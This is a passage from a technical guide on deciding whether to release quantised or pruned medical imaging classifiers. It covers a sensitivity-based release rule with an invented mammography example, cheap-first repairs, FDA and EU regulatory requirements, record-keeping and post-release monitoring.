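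The version that Guo and Shi selected was 60% smaller than the original. Its gap was 0.217, compared with the original's 0.225, on the images they used to select it, and 0.256, compared with 0.265, on new test images. Compression reduced the gap by less than 0.01 on each set of images, while the original model's gap differed by 0.04 between the two sets.

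## Deciding whether to release the compressed model

A clinic or manufacturer should write its release rule before testing, because afterwards someone can argue for releasing almost any version by picking favourable results. The doctors who run the screening programme should set the limits in that rule, because each limit is a judgement about how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for a cheaper model.

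### A release rule

Here is one possible rule for breast screening, applied to stored mammograms at the threshold the programme will use. "Worst plausible loss" means the upper end of the one-sided 95% range for the loss, calculated with the earlier paired formula.

| Measure | Release only if |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all women | Worst plausible loss is below 3 points |
| Sensitivity, each age band | Worst plausible loss is below 5 points |
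| Specificity, all women | Worst plausible loss is below 1 point |
| Flips among women with cancer | At most 8% change result, in either direction |
| Probability calibration | On recent examinations, scores in each age band add up to within 10% of the original's total |
| Age band with fewer than 100 cancers | No verdict; these women stay on the original model |

The cap on flips is needed because losses and gains can cancel. Suppose that, among 1,000 cancers, a compressed model missed 60 that the original found and found 60 that the original missed. The estimated loss would be zero and the worst plausible loss 1.8 percentage points, well within the margin. But a 12% flip rate suggests a poor conversion, and the losses and gains might not cancel in the next 1,000 cancers.

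The calibration limit needs no diagnoses, but it makes sense only if the original's probabilities were accurate to begin with.

The age bands have a wider margin than the whole programme because they contain fewer cancers, and a programme with more cases should narrow it. Below about 100 cancers, whether a version passes the test depends mostly on chance. If compression changes the result for six of 100 cancers, the compressed version passes only if it newly detects at least as many cancers as it newly misses.

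The margins also apply only if the clinic could keep the original model. A clinic whose equipment can't run the original should compare the compressed version with its current practice, such as having a single radiologist read every image. A version that fails the rule might still improve on current practice, but the clinic shouldn't describe it as equivalent to the original.

### One programme, two versions

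Suppose a programme tests an INT8 version on 1,000 women with cancer and 20,000 without. The numbers are invented.

| Age | Women with cancer | Original finds | Lost | Gained | Loss | Worst plausible loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 points | – | Too few |
| 40–49 | 150 | 117 | 12 | 3 | 6.0 | 10.2 | Fail |
| 50–59 | 300 | 258 | 8 | 7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | Pass |
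| 60–69 | 320 | 282 | 7 | 8 | −0.3 | 1.7 | Pass |
| 70 and over | 210 | 189 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | Pass |
| All | 1,000 | 861 | 34 | 23 | 1.1 | 2.3 | Pass |

Overall sensitivity falls from 86.1% to 85.0%, which passes. The result changes for 57 of the women with cancer (5.7%), which is under the cap. Among the healthy women, 400 get a new false alarm and 360 lose one, so specificity falls by 0.2 points, with a worst plausible loss of 0.4 points. A programme that looked only at totals would release the compressed model, but this model misses 12 cancers in women in their forties that the original found.

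An analyst who required proof of harm might also release this version, because McNemar's test on 12 losses and 3 gains gives p = 0.035, which is not significant after Holm's correction for four age bands (the strictest limit is 0.0125). The release rule instead requires evidence that the loss is small, and this version doesn't meet that requirement.

In the calibration check, the original model's probabilities add up to 30 cancers across 10,000 recent examinations of women in their forties, while the compressed model's add up to 23. In the other age bands, the totals differ by at most 4%. The team then finds that only 6 of the 256 images it used to set the compressed model's numeric ranges came from women under 50, so the software may have clipped signals that are common in dense breasts.

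The team converts the model again with 64 images from each of the four older age bands. It tests the new version on women whose images it had held back, including 160 in their forties with cancer. Among those 160, the new version misses four cancers that the original caught and catches three that the original missed. Sensitivity therefore falls by 0.6 percentage points, with a worst plausible loss of 3.3. The new version must also pass all the other release checks again, because a new conversion can change any patient's result. If it does, the programme can release it for women aged 40 and over and keep the original for younger women.

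If a team tests ten versions of the compressed model on the same women and keeps the best one, that version probably did well partly by luck. Before the first test, the team should divide its stored cancer cases into two parts, using one to choose between repairs and holding back the other for the final decision.

### Repairs, cheapest first

| Repair | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
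|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores that have shifted or shrunk in the same way for everyone | Worse ranking, or a shift in one group only |
| Better range-setting images | Clipped signals from patients or scanners missing from the sample | Coarsely rounded weights |
| Higher precision in sensitive layers | Damage that starts in a few layers | Damage spread across the network |
| 8 bits in place of 4 | Most of the rounding error | A faulty export, clipping or damage from pruning |
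| Further training with resampled groups | Losses that the remaining precision can make up for | Too few varied images of a group |
| Sending borderline cases to the original | Flips close to the threshold | Flips far from it |
| Not compressing | Every loss from compression | The original's own mistakes, or the lack of equipment |

Setting a new threshold takes only an afternoon if the clinic already has suitable patients. If doctors read the score as a probability, the same step should include temperature scaling. In the invented programme, one lower threshold for everyone would catch some of the cancers the compressed model misses in younger women, but it would also raise more false alarms in the age bands where compression had not caused more missed cancers.

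Changing the range-setting images means converting and testing the model again, but the new images don't need diagnoses. Keeping sensitive layers at higher precision takes longer, because an engineer has to find them by quantising the layers one at a time. The chip also has to support mixed precision. Going from 4 to 8 bits needs no search but doubles the space for the weights. It is often the better choice on a phone, because plain 4-bit rounding can ruin a network that 8-bit rounding barely affects.

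Further training is the first repair that needs labelled images, and it usually needs the manufacturer's help too. Resampling draws images from a small group more often, so that the group has more influence on the weights. Repeating images adds no new information, though, and near-identical copies did not narrow the gap in Liu and colleagues' tests on faces. Further training also changes scores that were fine before, so it needs the most thorough retest.

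The small device can score every image and forward only those with scores near the threshold to the original model, which keeps most of the benefit of compression. For one of Rane's INT8 networks, forwarding the 10% of images with the narrowest gaps would have left about one in six flips uncorrected. The method would work much worse for the compact networks in that study, which also flipped on images with wide gaps. The clinic needs a connection to a larger computer, though a mobile team could upload the images in the evening. A clinic could also forward all images from one age band, which requires recorded ages but no borderline range.

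If none of this works, the clinic should keep the original model, or ask whether a smaller network trained from scratch would do better than the compressed one.

### What regulators require

No regulator's text discussed here mentions quantisation or pruning, so a manufacturer has to work out how the general rules on software changes apply.

Many medical AI products reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that a change needs a new submission if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse.

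A change made only to improve cybersecurity, or only to bring the software back to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. For other changes, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, whether it requires new safety controls, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. Missing a cancer is a serious harm, so for a screening classifier the answer depends on how likely compression is to make it miss more cancers.

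Several other categories in the guidance cover changes similar to compression. Changing a software library counts as an "infrastructure" change, and supporting a new hardware platform counts as an "architecture" change. Completely rewriting the core algorithm may require a submission even if the performance claims stay the same. Rounding the weights keeps the network's design but changes nearly all their values, so manufacturers could reasonably disagree about which category applies.

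If the manufacturer concludes from its risk assessment that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must submit a new 510(k), even if all its routine tests go well. If it concludes otherwise but the tests give unexpected results, it must reconsider that decision. It must also compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, so that small losses can't add up over several versions without review.

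Alternatively, the manufacturer can obtain permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan, submitted with the device, that lists the intended changes, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

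Some of the agency's hypothetical examples resemble releasing a compressed model. In one, a manufacturer wants to speed up software that highlights possible cancers while keeping sensitivity and specificity above a preset level. The new version is 20% faster with statistically equivalent performance, and the manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission. In another, a modified patient monitor's sensitivity has to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. In a third, a manufacturer extends skin-lesion software to more smartphones.

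The FDA also recommends much of what is in the release rule. It advises manufacturers to test on data kept separate from development, evaluate high-risk patient groups, and compare the new version with both the original and the last modified one. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the FDA recommends recording the result and not making the change. Compression therefore seems to suit such a plan. The FDA has not said so, but a manufacturer can ask the agency for feedback before applying.

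The FDA may soon finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that this is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes an attempt by an international forum of device regulators to harmonise the rules on change plans.

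The Medical Device Regulation is one of two laws that apply in the European Union. Under it, manufacturers of the highest-risk devices need approval from the notified body, the independent organisation that certified the device, for a change that could affect safety or performance. Manufacturers of other certified devices must tell the notified body about substantial changes they plan. Some older devices are still sold under certificates from before the Regulation, but can no longer be sold under them if the manufacturer significantly changes the device's design or intended purpose.

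The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy. A manufacturer that expects to compress its classifier therefore has good reason to describe this in the first assessment. A clinic that substantially modifies a purchased high-risk classifier takes on the legal duties of a provider. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

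Without a specific rule, converting a model to 8-bit may or may not require review. Two manufacturers could make the same change and reach opposite conclusions about whether review is needed, and each would need to justify its conclusion in writing with its own test results.

### How much testing an 8-bit version needs

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version of the model that was tested, and that evaluators should report that version's precision. He tested several compressed language models at different weight precisions. They still passed the standard short safety tests, but about a quarter of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes. The share stayed between 24% and 27% across compression levels, and Ferrara accepts that stronger compression may not make a model more biased. His results show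 that a standard test can miss a problem, but not that compression caused it. They are also weak evidence about image classifiers, because they come from language models.

The argument doesn't depend on those results. Medical imaging has better examples, such as the anaemia classifier that lost much of its sensitivity when researchers converted it to INT8 with standard tools.

The argument against a full re-evaluation, with new patients and radiologists, is that it is disproportionate when compression often has almost no effect on a model's results. In FairQuant, for example, plain 8-bit rounding barely affected the skin-lesion networks. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough for many software changes. Expensive reviews could also delay cheaper models for the clinics that need them most.

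That is a good argument against a new clinical trial for every conversion, but a weak one against testing the converted file, because nobody can tell beforehand which 8-bit conversions will be bad. In Kotla and Gomez's mammogram study, the same network design and settings gave a good conversion after one training run and a poor one after another. Running the original and converted models on stored images with known diagnoses takes hours of computing and no new patients. If the converted model passes the release rule, the manufacturer has evidence that the change is small, and if it fails, a larger evaluation is proportionate.

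### The record to keep

A manufacturer that releases several versions has to be able to tell later which one scored a given patient. The record for each version should contain:

- a unique version number and a digital fingerprint of the exact file, with the version of the original it came from
- the bits used in each layer, the share of weights pruned, and the name, version and settings of the conversion tool
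- the range-setting images, with the patients' ages and the scanners
- the chip and the version of the software that runs the network on it
- the threshold and any rescaling of the scores
- the release rule, the lost and gained results in every patient group, any versions that failed, and who approved the release.

The version number should also appear beside each patient's score. US rules already require manufacturers to document design changes, even those that don't need a regulatory submission.

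The clinic should record its scanners' software too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, most of them in the UK's breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions and settings. The audit did not measure the effect of these differences on classifiers, but other researchers have observed one.

### After release

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial classifier on 55,916 past screening examinations from Grampian in Scotland. At the manufacturer's threshold, it would have recalled nearly half of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5%. After the manufacturer chose a new threshold, the researchers noticed that the recall rate on four of the five mammography units jumped partway through the period.

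The classifier had not changed, but the four units had each received a software upgrade, at different times. The classifier's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, while the first human reader's recall rate barely changed. With a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for those after it, the classifier recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first reader.

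The study used old images, so no woman was recalled by mistake, but mistaken recalls could have overwhelmed a live programme. An equipment upgrade could also harm a compressed model because the fixed ranges for its internal signals come from images taken before the upgrade. The software might clip signals from new images that fall outside those ranges. A clinic should rerun its tests after an equipment upgrade, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

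An upgrade can improve some models' results and worsen others'. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models that classify breast lesions from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. After an update to the imaging software, the AUC rose for two models (from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934) and fell for another (from 0.894 to 0.847).

A new version of the classifier can also improve on average but do worse for some patients. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of one commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Of the 737 cancers found by screening, 58 received the highest risk score only from the new version and 11 only from the old one. Of the 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, 23 received it only from the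 new version and 24 only from the old one. The new version also gave the highest score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled without finding cancer, up from 774.

A fixed test set is a convenient first check. In *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, Taib, James and colleagues compared two versions of another mammography product on 600 cases from a UK scheme that normally tests radiologists. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, with no significant difference. A set of that size can catch a broken update quickly, but it has too few cancers to check performance in most age bands.

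Once the model is in use, the referral rate is the easiest figure to watch. If a programme screens 1,000 women a week and refers 10%, chance can move the weekly rate by about two percentage points either way, so a jump like the one in Grampian would be obvious within a week. The clinic should plot the rate separately for each scanner and age band.

The clinic in the invented programme would not see the loss in its referral rate. If 0.3% of women in their forties have cancer, losing 6 points of sensitivity lowers their referral rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. To catch such a loss, the clinic can run the original model overnight on a random sample of recent images, count the images whose result differs between the two models, and compare the models' total predicted cancers in each age band. For every cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, it should also identify which version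 scored the woman's last images, though these diagnoses often come a year or more after the screening.

The programme should decide in advance what would make it go back to the original model, such as a flip rate twice as high as in the release test. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Going back from a compressed model is easy if the clinic still has the original file, its threshold and a computer that can run it.
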